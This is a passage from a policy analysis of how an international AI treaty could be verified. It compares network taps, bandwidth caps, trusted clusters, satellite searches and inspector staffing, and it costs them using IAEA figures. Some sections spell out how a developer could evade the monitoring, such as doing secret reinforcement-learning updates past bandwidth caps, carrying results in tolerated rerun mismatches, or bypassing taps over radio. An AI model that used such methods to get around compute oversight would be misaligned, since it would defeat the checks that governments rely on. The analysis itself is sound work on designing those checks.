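| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Work left for people |
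|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of what they do | States may not trust the chips' suppliers, and old chips may need replacing | Vetting designs and factories, replacing chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips | Installing and guarding taps |
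| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems | Installing sensors, running a trusted computer cluster |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | A state may involve only a few loyal people | Checking reports, protecting sources |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Some people lie well | Interviewers and interpreters |
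| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Agents and analysts |

The three human layers could start first because they need little new technology. For the technical layers, engineers still need reliable ways to compare a finished chip with its published design and to predict how much power an AI workload should draw. At a site with 200,000 H100s, a 10 percent error in estimating the chips' work could hide the use of 20,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week.

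### Recording traffic, then checking a sample

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford paper by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes putting purpose-built devices in data centers and building a separate data center that both sides have verified. That center could run checks on one side's secret records without revealing them to the other.

The scheme is designed around four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One is that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so small sites would need the devices too. Another is that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. The scheme should therefore work even in bad conditions, but it would need equipment in far more buildings than a treaty limited to the largest sites would.

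Most of these designs record everything and check a little of it later. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable and hashes it. As with Shavit's snapshots, the developer keeps the data and the verification body gets only the hashes. The body later picks some hashes at random, and the developer must feed the matching data into a secure computer. The computer confirms that the data matches the hashes, reruns the work and reports whether the work followed the rules. Because the record comes from the cable, the method also works with chips that can't log their own activity.

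The sample of records can be small. If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be about 0.2 percent of a year's work at a site with 200,000 H100s. If every record covered the same amount of computing, about 1,500 random checks a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding the run.

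### Three racks inside the data center

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft that MIRI published in June to attract criticism, describes a verification system for existing data centers. The system is meant to be ready for use within weeks or months, using parts that are already on sale.

The secure computer would be in the developer's own building, so confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. It would consist of at least three small clusters from different suppliers. The developer's side would trust one, the verification body another and a third party the last. All the clusters would receive the same data, and their answers would have to match before any result left the room. Cankaya thinks the installation might fit in three server racks.

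At three racks per site, 100 sites would need 300 racks and 500 sites would need 1,500, a trivial amount of hardware. Guarding the racks would be harder than supplying them, because every installation handles model weights and customer data, and leaking even a few bits to the verification body could matter. A few shared centers would be easier to protect, but developers would have to send their secrets there.

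The taps work best for inference, which means running a finished model for users. Cankaya would tap the cables around groups of a few hundred chips, since users' requests and the model's answers have to cross them. Training involves much heavier traffic among thousands of chips. Cankaya's earlier research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, gives the example of Google's groups of more than 9,000 chips. A whole training run for a leading model could take place inside one such group without crossing any tap between groups. Verifiers would then have to rely on taps on the building's outside connections and its storage network.

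Reruns also have to reproduce the original result, but chips round numbers differently depending on how they divide the work. To solve this, Cankaya proposes that developers log the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how they split up the work and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya has reproduced results exactly with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but the program used is still inefficient.

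Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the three clusters. They show, without revealing private data, that someone did a calculation correctly. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to generate a proof for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words. That is too slow for routine use, but it might become acceptable for a small sample.

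### Capping the traffic

A cheaper idea is to limit how much data can move between racks, without inspecting the data itself. During training, chips must constantly exchange gradients, the corrections they make to the model's weights, whereas separate copies of a model need to exchange little data during inference.

Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, suggests capping data transfer at 100 kilobytes per second for each server rack, which holds about 100 H100-equivalents. Simple devices on the cables would check the limit. In ordinary training, a large model like the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 makes a full exchange of gradients, about 1.3 terabytes, roughly every ten seconds. Under the cap, one exchange would take 155 days. Clymer expects that governments could securely impose such limits with a year of preparation.

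Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two servers with two A100 chips each. They measured the traffic between the servers for several kinds of work:

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s |
| Training designed to need little communication | Bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
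| Text generation | About 10 KB/s |

A limit of 1 MB/s separated training from inference in all these cases. It also exposed DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers work separately and combine their results only occasionally (every 500 steps in this test). DiLoCo cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still easy to see.

The test used small models and only four chips. The monitoring software ran on the developer's own machines, where an average programmer could fake the readings. It took a reading only every 15 seconds, so a cheater could send data between readings until a separate alarm for hourly traffic went off.

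The two proposed limits differ by a factor of ten. Clymer divides the 480 trillion tokens that Google processed each month by Google's roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, which gives an average of about 20 KB/s per rack. But many of those chips may do other work, and a busy rack needs more than the average. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1 at full speed would need about 1.4 MB/s. A cap of 100 KB/s would also block the image generation in their test. A workable cap would probably have to be higher than Clymer's, at least for some racks, and cheaters could use the extra bandwidth.

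Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem. Most of the computing goes to attempting tasks, which is inference, and much less to updating the model's weights. Clymer describes how a developer could run the attempts on declared servers and do the updates in a secret data center with 5 percent of its chips. Sending a three-gigabyte piece of the new model to each rack would take about eight hours at 100 KB/s, which is slow but might be tolerable. The developer would also have to get the results of the attempts out past the taps. In the prototypes Clymer describes, reruns can differ from the original in about 1 percent of outputs without raising suspicion. That could be enough to carry the results, because developers can train on only the most informative attempts.

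Clymer concludes that the cap alone would hardly slow training, and that at least one of three further measures is necessary:

- showing that declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of a server's computing or memory
- cutting the unexplained share of outputs below 0.01 percent
- erasing the servers' memory every few minutes

The third looks impractical. To prove that a machine holds no hidden model, inspectors would wipe its memory by filling it with random data, then demand pieces of that data at short notice. Cankaya estimates that a wipe takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours if they contain solid-state drives. One 30-minute wipe a day would use 2 percent of the servers' time, and a wipe every few minutes would leave no time for anything else. Clymer later wrote that proof of memory and more exact reruns could probably be ready quickly if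 needed.

Even a perfect cap would work only for some treaties, such as one in which states agree to stop training models but keep using existing ones. If a treaty banned only training runs above a threshold, companies would keep training smaller models, and the verification body would need another way to monitor the sites where they did so.

### Making rivals trust the equipment

If two hostile governments relied on a tap, the one whose data center it monitors would worry that it leaks secrets, and the other would worry that somebody had altered it to produce false records. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, but according to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One difficulty is that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip during production without changing its visible layout.

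*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that tries to avoid the need for a processor both sides trust. The verification body would use its own processors to calculate hashes of the data entering and leaving the cluster. A glass splitter would send an identical copy of their output to the developer, who could recalculate every hash and confirm that nothing else had left the building. Both sides would need to trust only the splitter and similar optical parts, which they could examine under a microscope or send to a laboratory.

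The device would also erase any messages hidden in the timing and addressing of the data. This requires random numbers that neither side controls, so each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two numbers.

This looks more promising than trying to agree on a trusted chip, but it adds labor because each side would have to design, build and maintain its own processors, and the three clusters would need three teams. An owner could also try to bypass the taps by sending data over radio or power lines. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections to prevent this.

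### The price of the equipment

Cankaya's research note on taps has the most detailed prices. To monitor the outside connections of a site with 200,000 chips, it budgets for about 150 programmable processors at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. The total of $885,000 assumes a hundred times as much traffic as Cankaya calculated from users' requests alone. The table compares this total with other estimates. It uses Epoch AI's estimate that Colossus 1 in Memphis, a site of that size, cost $9.3 billion to build.

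| Equipment for one site | Share of site's cost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on outside connections | 0.01% | $885,000 |
| Taps on the storage network | 0.3–0.5% | $28–47 million |
| Taps on optical cables between chips | 0.2–1.5% | $19–140 million |
| Defenses against radio and other hidden channels | Under 1% | Under $93 million |
| Cankaya's target for the whole system | Under 10%, ideally under 1% | Under $930 million, ideally under $93 million |

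The world's 20 million H100-equivalents would fill 100 sites of 200,000 each. Taps on all the sites' outside connections would cost about $89 million, less than the IAEA has spent on its present equipment. Taps on the optical cables between chips would cost $1.9 billion to $14 billion. Racks that use copper cables inside are harder to tap. Cankaya expects that taps for them would be expensive and that production couldn't begin for at least a year.

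The equipment budget therefore depends on whether inspectors have to see inside a training cluster. If they only need to check inference, equipment would cost little compared with staff.

The next table puts the three main designs side by side. Dashes mark missing figures.

| | Oxford scheme | MIRI's 2026 system | Bandwidth limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Devices in data centers, one shared center | Taps, plus about three racks per site | One limiter per rack |
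| Unit price | – | Under $10,000 per tap | – |
| Development cost | – | Small team for a few months, for a demonstration device only | About two person-weeks for simple software |
| Time until usable | About five years | Weeks or months, as a target | About one year for secure devices |
| Lost computing | – | Negligible for outside taps | Little for text, more for images |
| Tests | – | Separate parts only | Four chips in 2026 |

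If the small team were five engineers working for four months at $500,000 a year each, the demonstration device would cost about $830,000 in pay. A product ready for use between rival states would cost far more, because it would also need testing against attacks and factories prepared to make it.

A site with 200,000 chips would need 2,000 limiters, one for each rack. If each cost $10,000, Cankaya's upper price for a tap, the total would be $20 million, or about 0.2 percent of the site's cost.

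Broken devices could cost owners more than the slight delay that working ones cause. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips serving users might earn $100,000 a day, and it would earn nothing while a failed tap cut it off. So the body would need spare parts and technicians close to each site.

### Installing, guarding and repairing

If two technicians spent two hours on each rack, fitting 2,000 limiters would take 8,000 person-hours, or almost five person-years. The same work on all 200,000 racks in the world would take about 470 person-years. Installing taps at the edge of the building would take much less time because there are fewer of them.

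After that, Cankaya's system would still require constant monitoring of who enters the building, which machines they touch, the cabling of the taps and the outside perimeter. Inspectors would also randomly check the optical parts, sensors and seals. Cameras and sensors could do much of the monitoring, but Cankaya also mentions guards and suggests that inspection teams include people from different backgrounds who monitor one another.

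Staffing depends more on whether states accept cameras in place of guards than on the choice of device. If states insist on two guards at all hours, each site would still need about ten people, the same as without monitoring hardware.

The random checks would take less work. Suppose an owner disabled 20 of the 2,000 limiters at a site and used those racks for a secret training run. The racks would hold about 2,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 73 days. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one disabled limiter, inspectors would need to examine about 280 of the 2,000. If each examination took an hour, monthly rounds would take about two person-years of work a year, plus travel.

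Technicians would also have to run the computers that do the checking. Cankaya wants states to be able to change the screening programs as the rules change, so each side would have to review every new version. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes comparable data centers that engineers could build today with proven technology. Their task is easier because they run fixed software and have very limited connections. No one has published a staff number for the auditing computers in MIRI's system, and Cankaya has not yet settled how to install them or supply them with power securely.

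### False alarms

When a rerun doesn't match the record, the cause could be cheating, a computer fault or a mistake in the checking software. The treaty could collapse over a bug if the verification body treats every mismatch as a violation, but cheaters will use technical excuses if it routinely accepts them. Cankaya wants engineers to find the usual causes of false alarms before the system goes into service. The two sides would also agree on a procedure that reveals more information at each step until they know the cause, though Cankaya doesn't specify the steps.

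A missing record would be the clearest case, because it would mean the developer had failed the check. If the three clusters disagreed, no result would leave the room and an investigation would begin. The verification body's cluster could also cause disagreements on purpose, because each one could leak one bit of secret information, so the two sides would need to agree on how many to tolerate.

Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, because the rules it is designed to check include bans on particular uses of AI, and a single conversation could violate one. A treaty that only limits the size of training runs would need far fewer checks. The table assumes 100 false alarms per million checks, 20 inspector-days to resolve each alarm, and 52 days a year in the field for each inspector, as at the IAEA. These inputs are illustrative, since no one has published a false-alarm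 rate for a complete system.

| | One million checks a day | 1,500 checks a year at each of 500 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per year | 365 million | 750,000 |
| False alarms per year | 36,500 | 75 |
| Inspectors needed | 14,000 | 29 |

Monitoring hardware could therefore greatly reduce the number of staff needed to verify a treaty with a training threshold. If the treaty also regulates how people use AI, the hardware could create more work than it saves unless software resolves nearly all the alarms without a visit.

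Bandwidth limits would also cause false alarms. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, loading a model onto the servers exceeded the limit every time, although the transfer was legitimate. They suggest allowing occasional bursts or sending each model through a trusted server first. They would also adjust the limits to each cluster's work, so analysts would have to negotiate exceptions with owners and check later that the exceptions were still justified.

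### From prototypes to a working system

Commercial network taps already do similar work. The Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 of them to keep timestamped records of trading. For AI, Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite prototype taps by two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, and a bandwidth limiter by Amodo. A complete system would still have to survive attacks by people trying to cheat it.

The field is small. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a workshop of about 40 people who agreed on most of a first design but were short of engineers and money. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, proposed a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, provide shared test equipment and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. IFP also wants at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which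 would help lead the consortium, but that sum would cover all of the center's work.

Experts disagree about how much states could already verify. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of computing between training and inference as verifiable "today or in the near future". Harack and colleagues think rules on data center computing can't be verified today, but expect that they can be after about five years of serious effort. Cankaya's figure of weeks or months is a design goal and doesn't include the time needed to develop and test the system.

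Most of this work is happening in the West. Cankaya found that mainland China has almost no researchers working on AI treaty verification. China would have to examine the devices and probably build its own versions before allowing them in its data centers. Training engineers to do this could take longer than building the first prototypes.

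## Finding undeclared data centers

Inspectors and monitoring hardware can only check chips that the verification body knows about. Looking for the others is mostly desk work, and neither Shavit's nor Baker's calculation counts the analysts who would do it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that enforcement of an AI treaty would fail first at this search.

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, divide enforcement into three tasks: making sure monitored chips are used within the rules, getting all new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. For each task, they ask how small a data center can be before known methods stop working.

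They think that dealing with known sites and tracking new chips will remain feasible as sites get smaller. The authorities can cut the power to any site they know about, and new chips are easy to track because so few companies make them. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could halt chip production. Hidden sites are harder to find as they get smaller because they leave fewer traces and look more like ordinary buildings.

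If states track all new chips from the first day, analysts only have to search for chips made before then. A budget could then fund a large team in the first years and a smaller one later, since the owners of hidden chips could not easily replace them.

### Who would look where

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including those by Scher, Wasil, Harack, Baker and their colleagues. Seven of the eight use on-site inspectors, but two list no method for finding hidden sites. The table shows how many proposals include each source of information. Its last two columns are inferred from the powers that states and international bodies usually have.

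| Source | Proposals, of eight | Work for the verification body | Work for states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 6 | Buying commercial images, examining suspicious sites | Taking and interpreting sharper images |
| Electricity use | 5 | Comparing it with declared chips | Collecting records from utilities |
| Whistleblowers | 5 | Receiving and checking reports | Protecting them by law |
| Spies and interviews | 4 | Interviewing staff | Running spies, passing on tips |
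| Illegal chip trade | 2 | Comparing sales with the chip register | Checking customs records, investigating smugglers |
| Financial records | 2 | Following up leads | Obtaining the records from banks |
| Intercepted communications | 2 | Checking any tips that result | Intercepting and analyzing them |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the use of human sources as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year to prepare. Scher and colleagues expect states to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. Baker and colleagues would also use documents from companies that supply data centers with other specialized equipment.

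Sales records are more useful for identifying owners than for finding buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site. This limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a day and a half.

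### The limit at 10 megawatts

Analysts recognize data centers in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with several towers stands out.

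Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts could find most data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioning units.

This number depends on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The software found all the sites above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. The largest site it missed used 3.2 megawatts, so the software wasn't tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The cooling evidence supports a limit of roughly 5 to 10 megawatts, since cooling towers are too expensive for smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller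 sites than public researchers can.

A limit set by power also allows more computing as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of IT power. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. At the 2028 ratio, 10 megawatts would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

Deliberate concealment makes all of this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten write that analysts could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest of these would be hard to conceal. They have little evidence and call their range very uncertain.

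### More buildings to rule out

A companion forum post to the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), concludes that states could probably enforce a pause in AI development as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But a treaty limits the total FLOP in a run, and a developer could reach the same total with fewer chips by running them for longer. The next table combines the paper's figures on data centers with the training speeds used earlier (40 percent of an H100's 8-bit peak).

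| H100-equivalents at the site | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 335–1,325 | 1.5 days | 15 days | 146 days |
| 1,000 | 1,325–30,000 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 100 | 10,000–30,000 | 146 days | 4 years | 40 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s could do 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, about half the compute used in the largest known training run. If a ban starts well below that level, satellite images alone are not enough to enforce it against a patient developer.

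Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a set size. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10²⁵, and Miotti's group and Aguirre each chose 10²⁷. Finishing runs of these sizes within a year would take about 40, 400 and 40,000 H100s, respectively. Only a site with 40,000 H100s would be easy to see. Miotti's group and Aguirre would also require licenses above 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers could break that rule at small hidden sites.

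A lower threshold gives analysts many more buildings to check. Suppose one analyst needs two working days to establish that an existing data center has no undeclared AI chips. Checking every data center above 10 megawatts would then take 3 to 13 person-years, while checking every one above 0.1 megawatts would take 100 to 300. The data center counts behind these estimates come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim and probably miss many sites in China.

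A hidden site might also be in a building that isn't known to be a data center. The United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers, and many of them use at least as much power as a site with 100 H100-equivalents would. Reviewing a million buildings at one hour each would take 625 person-years. Software could screen the buildings first, but if it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the million, analysts would still have to examine 10,000 buildings, which would take 100 person-years at two days each.

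Each time better algorithms led states to lower the threshold, analysts would have to search again for sites that had been below the old one.

### What the IAEA's analysts do

The IAEA employs specialists for similar work on nuclear sites, and its job notices describe three of these roles. *Satellite Imagery Analyst (P3)* (2024) describes an analyst who uses images to check states' declarations and help inspectors plan visits. The analyst in *Safeguards Information Analyst (Nuclear Trade) (P3)* studies trade data, and the one in *Associate SG Information Analyst (State Declarations)(P2)* (2026) looks for discrepancies in states' reports. An AI body could use the same three roles for data center images, chip sales and the chip register.

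The IAEA doesn't appear to publish how many satellite imagery analysts it employs. Its 2026 budget for information analysis is €14.4 million, which might support around 64 people at the safeguards department's 2023 spending of about €224,000 per employee, including equipment and travel. The job advertisement *Senior Safeguards Analyst (Satellite Imagery) (P5)* (2024) offers tax-free base pay from $92,731 a year, plus allowances, and requires at least ten years' experience. An AI body could probably recruit imagery analysts at similar pay, since they need not be AI engineers.

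The IAEA reports that it acquired 1,951 commercial satellite images in 2019, about five a day and more than twice the 936 it acquired in 2018. Searching a whole country would require far more imagery. When Development Seed, a mapping company, looked for high-voltage power lines for the World Bank, it had to process tens of millions of images per country at about half a meter per pixel. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because mapping software cuts large pictures into small tiles, but the IAEA's analysts mostly examine particular places rather than whole countries.

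Satellite images have no standard price. Development Seed left them out of its published costs because each buyer negotiates its own contract with the satellite companies. A treaty body could spend less by starting with large buildings near major power lines, but it might miss data centers elsewhere.

Baker reports that the organization for the global nuclear test ban treaty had about $100 million for verification in 2020. Its system is designed around 300 sensor stations, which can detect explosions from far away. An AI chip produces no signal that sensors could detect at such a distance, so an AI body couldn't replace its analysts with a similar network.

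### Tips from intelligence agencies

The IAEA can manage with a small analysis budget partly because other people find the suspicious sites. Baker reviewed the four countries where the agency had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, the investigations began mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies:

- In Syria, Western agencies told the IAEA about a secret reactor after Israel had bombed it, and about three other suspected sites.
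- In North Korea, the IAEA acted on American information.
- In Iran, tips led the agency to the first two sites. Iran reported a third itself, reportedly after learning that Western intelligence had already found it.

The fourth country was Iraq, where the UN Security Council had given inspectors exceptional powers after the Gulf War. The IAEA's normal procedures did not start the investigation in any of the four countries. Baker notes that nearly all these cases involved states that had not accepted the agency's wider inspection powers, so its own analysts might do better where it has those powers. The cases also can't show how many secret sites nobody found.

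Much of the cost of searching for undeclared data centers is in the budgets of intelligence agencies. A treaty body's accounts would not show what governments spend on spies and military satellites. Those agencies watch other countries for many reasons, so it would be hard to decide how much of their spending to count as treaty verification.

The body also couldn't count on governments for intelligence. They share it with the IAEA voluntarily and inconsistently, and they may withhold it to protect a source or an ally. Other countries may suspect that a tip is false, so the body would need enough of its own analysts to check the tips it receives.

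Checking trade records can be useful even when a state denies everything. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, to shield radiation therapy rooms, but the agency found shipping documents that gave the purpose as acid filtration. An AI treaty analyst might similarly compare an owner's explanation for buying cooling equipment with the supplier's records.

### Teams on call

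Satellite images and tips are rarely enough to confirm what a suspected site contains. The New Arab's *IAEA stresses 'urgency' to verify Iran's nuclear material* reports that in 2026 the IAEA watched vehicles at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan by satellite but could not confirm what was happening inside. It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared a year earlier. An AI treaty body would need a challenge inspection to resolve a similar suspicion about a data center.

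The visits themselves would need few people. The MIRI agreement allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each of the United States and China. If inspectors used the full quota and each visit took four people five days, they would spend 800 person-days a year in the field. At the IAEA's rate of 52 field days a year per inspector, that would take about 15 inspectors. If 50 countries each had 20 such inspections a year, the body would need about 385.

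Keeping inspectors ready to leave at any time takes more staff than the 40 visits do. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a computer leaves no comparable trace once it is removed, so inspectors would have to arrive before the owner could clear the site. Keeping a team of four ready at all hours in each of the two countries would take about 42 people, at 5.2 people per post. Some of them could do analysis or routine inspections while they waited.

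Analysts may have to work on a case for years after the visit. From 2019, IAEA inspectors visited undeclared locations in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at three of them. The IAEA's board had asked for a full assessment of any undeclared material in the country, and the director general was still reporting to it about these locations in 2025 (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

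Even countries under no particular suspicion take up analysts' time. In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA and the wider inspection powers in force. For 61 of them, the agency was still evaluating whether they had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

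## One calculation for three designs

Each published design covers only part of a verification body's work. Shavit counts the people who examine chips, MIRI's agreement requires inspectors on site without saying how many, and Cankaya prices devices but not the technicians who maintain them. A government choosing between these designs would want the full cost of each for the same treaty. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, so the totals below are illustrations rather than forecasts. Many of the inputs are guesses that readers can replace with their own.

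IFP used a similar method for a national agency, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It sorted the center's duties into four groups and estimated the cost of each, for a total of $52 million a year. Support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing brought the budget to $84 million, so an estimate that covered only the main duties would have missed almost 40 percent of it. The center tests AI models and doesn't inspect data centers, so its budget is no guide to the cost of a treaty.

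Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and covers 500 declared data centers. Together they hold the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 40,000 each on average.

### Inspectors for periodic visits

The number of inspectors needed for visits follows from five inputs:

```
field inspectors = (sites × visits a year × team size × days per visit)
                   / field days per inspector per year
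```

If teams of four visit each of the 500 sites four times a year, and each visit takes seven days including travel, they spend 56,000 inspector-days in the field. At 100 field days per inspector, that requires 560 inspectors. With monitoring hardware, one visit a year by a team of three might be enough, which would require 105 inspectors.

A hundred field days is optimistic. IAEA inspectors average about 52, and at that rate the two designs would need 1,077 and 202 inspectors.

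Four visits a year are enough only if the chips keep reliable records. At 40 percent of peak speed, a site with 40,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days, so it could start and finish a run between visits three months apart. Without records, inspectors would have to visit each site about ten times a year to be sure of arriving during such a run, and the body would need 1,400 inspectors. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, the run would take less than four days, so each site would need 100 visits a year and the body would need 14,000 inspectors.

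Keeping two posts staffed around the clock at every site takes only 5,150 people, at 5.2 people per post. If each site needs more than about 37 visits a year, stationing inspectors there takes fewer people than sending teams.

### What a post costs

No published figure gives the full cost of employing an international inspector, but two rough methods give similar answers.

One way to estimate the annual cost of an inspector starts from pay. In 2026, OPCW's *Inspector (Advanced Health and Safety Specialist) (P-3) Rehire (Re-advertised)* offered about $8,714 a month, or $105,000 a year. IFP multiplies salaries by 1.8 to get the all-in cost of a post, a ratio it takes from the budget of the center's parent agency, which gives $188,000. Inspectors also travel far more than most civil servants. The 560 inspectors would make 8,000 trips a year, which adds $57,000 per inspector at an assumed $4,000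 per trip. The total is about $245,000.

The other method starts from the €224,000 that the IAEA's safeguards department spent per employee in 2023. That is $243,000 at the average rate of €0.923 to the dollar used in the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025). Adding a share of the agency's central administration costs would raise it to about $310,000.

The close match between the two methods is partly luck, because the price of a trip is a guess. The calculation uses a low value of $190,000, a middle value of $250,000 and a high value of $310,000. All three may be too low in the long run. According to its 2026–2027 budget, the IAEA sets no money aside for its staff's health insurance in retirement, and it owed €409 million for this at the end of 2023.

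Pay also depends on where the body has its headquarters. A 2025 advertisement on Impactpool, a job site, listed a P-4 post at the OPCW in The Hague at about $126,000 a year. UN Talent's *What's the salary for a P-4 contract in Switzerland?* estimates at least $168,000 for the same grade, a third more. The second figure is only a job board's estimate, but basing a large inspectorate in Geneva rather than The Hague could add tens of millions of dollars a year to its pay bill.

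AI specialists need a separate cost figure. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee and an all-in cost of about $350,000, and it warns that senior researchers would cost more. *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories*, from ICSC, the commission that oversees UN pay, sets net base pay for an under-secretary-general at $173,372 in 2026. Adding the 84.7 percent cost-of-living supplement that UN Talent gives for Switzerland would bring that pay to about $320,000. Even that is too little for senior AI engineers, so a body bound by this scale would have to borrow them from governments or companies. The middle case uses IFP's $350,000. The high case uses $900,000, which is a senior engineer's pay of $500,000 multiplied by 1.8.

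### The other staff

All three designs need analysts to search for undeclared data centers. Estimates range from a handful of people to several hundred, depending on how small a site the treaty covers, so the middle case assumes 100 analysts. It also includes 42 inspectors on call for challenge inspections. If monitoring hardware produced 75 false alarms a year, these inspectors could also resolve them, and each inspector would spend about 36 working days a year doing so.

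The designs differ most in how many technicians they need. For visits and continuous presence, the calculation includes one technician for every ten sites to maintain cameras and seals. For the hardware design, it includes one at each site. An average site would have 400 racks, each with its own bandwidth limiter. If the owner disabled 20 of these limiters, a technician would have to examine about 55 a month to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. At an hour each, these checks would take 40 percent of the technician's working year, leaving the rest for repairs.

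The visit and continuous-presence designs each have 50 AI specialists. The hardware design has 100, because somebody has to review every new version of the software that checks the records. IFP expects one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, and the middle case uses one for every eight.

These numbers cover only a treaty that limits the size of training runs. Approving each run, as under MIRI's agreement, could take about 940 more reviewers.

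### Equipment and the trusted data center

The IAEA's safeguards equipment cost about $200,000 for each place the agency inspects. Equipping 500 data centers at that price would cost $100 million, or $20 million a year if the equipment lasts five years.

The hardware design also needs 200,000 limiters, one for every rack. If each costs $5,000, the price of the processors in Cankaya's taps, the total would be $1 billion, or $200 million a year over five years. This excludes installation and the cost of developing a device that rival states would trust.

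Visits and monitoring hardware both produce records that somebody has to test on computers both sides trust. The nearest published cost estimate is for a rather different facility. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an American center with high-security computing for testing dangerous AI capabilities, with a set-up cost of $155–275 million and a yearly budget of $67–155 million. The middle case spreads a set-up cost of $215 million over five years. It leaves out the yearly budget because the treaty body's own specialists would do the work, but it also omits the cost of electricity.

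Cankaya would put three racks in each data center instead. Filling 1,500 racks with 100 H100s each would cost about $4.7 billion at 2025 prices. Putting only one eight-chip server in each rack would reduce the cost to about $370 million.

The middle case then looks like this, with costs in millions of dollars a year:

| | Periodic visits | Continuous presence | Monitoring hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
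| Inspectors at declared sites | 560 | 5,150 | 105 |
| Inspectors on call | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Analysts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Technicians | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| AI specialists | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Managers and support staff | 100 | 674 | 106 |
| **Total staff** | **902** | **6,066** | **953** |
| Cost of AI specialists | 18 | 18 | 35 |
| Cost of all other staff | 213 | 1,504 | 213 |
| Equipment | 20 | 20 | 220 |
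| Trusted data center | 43 | – | 43 |
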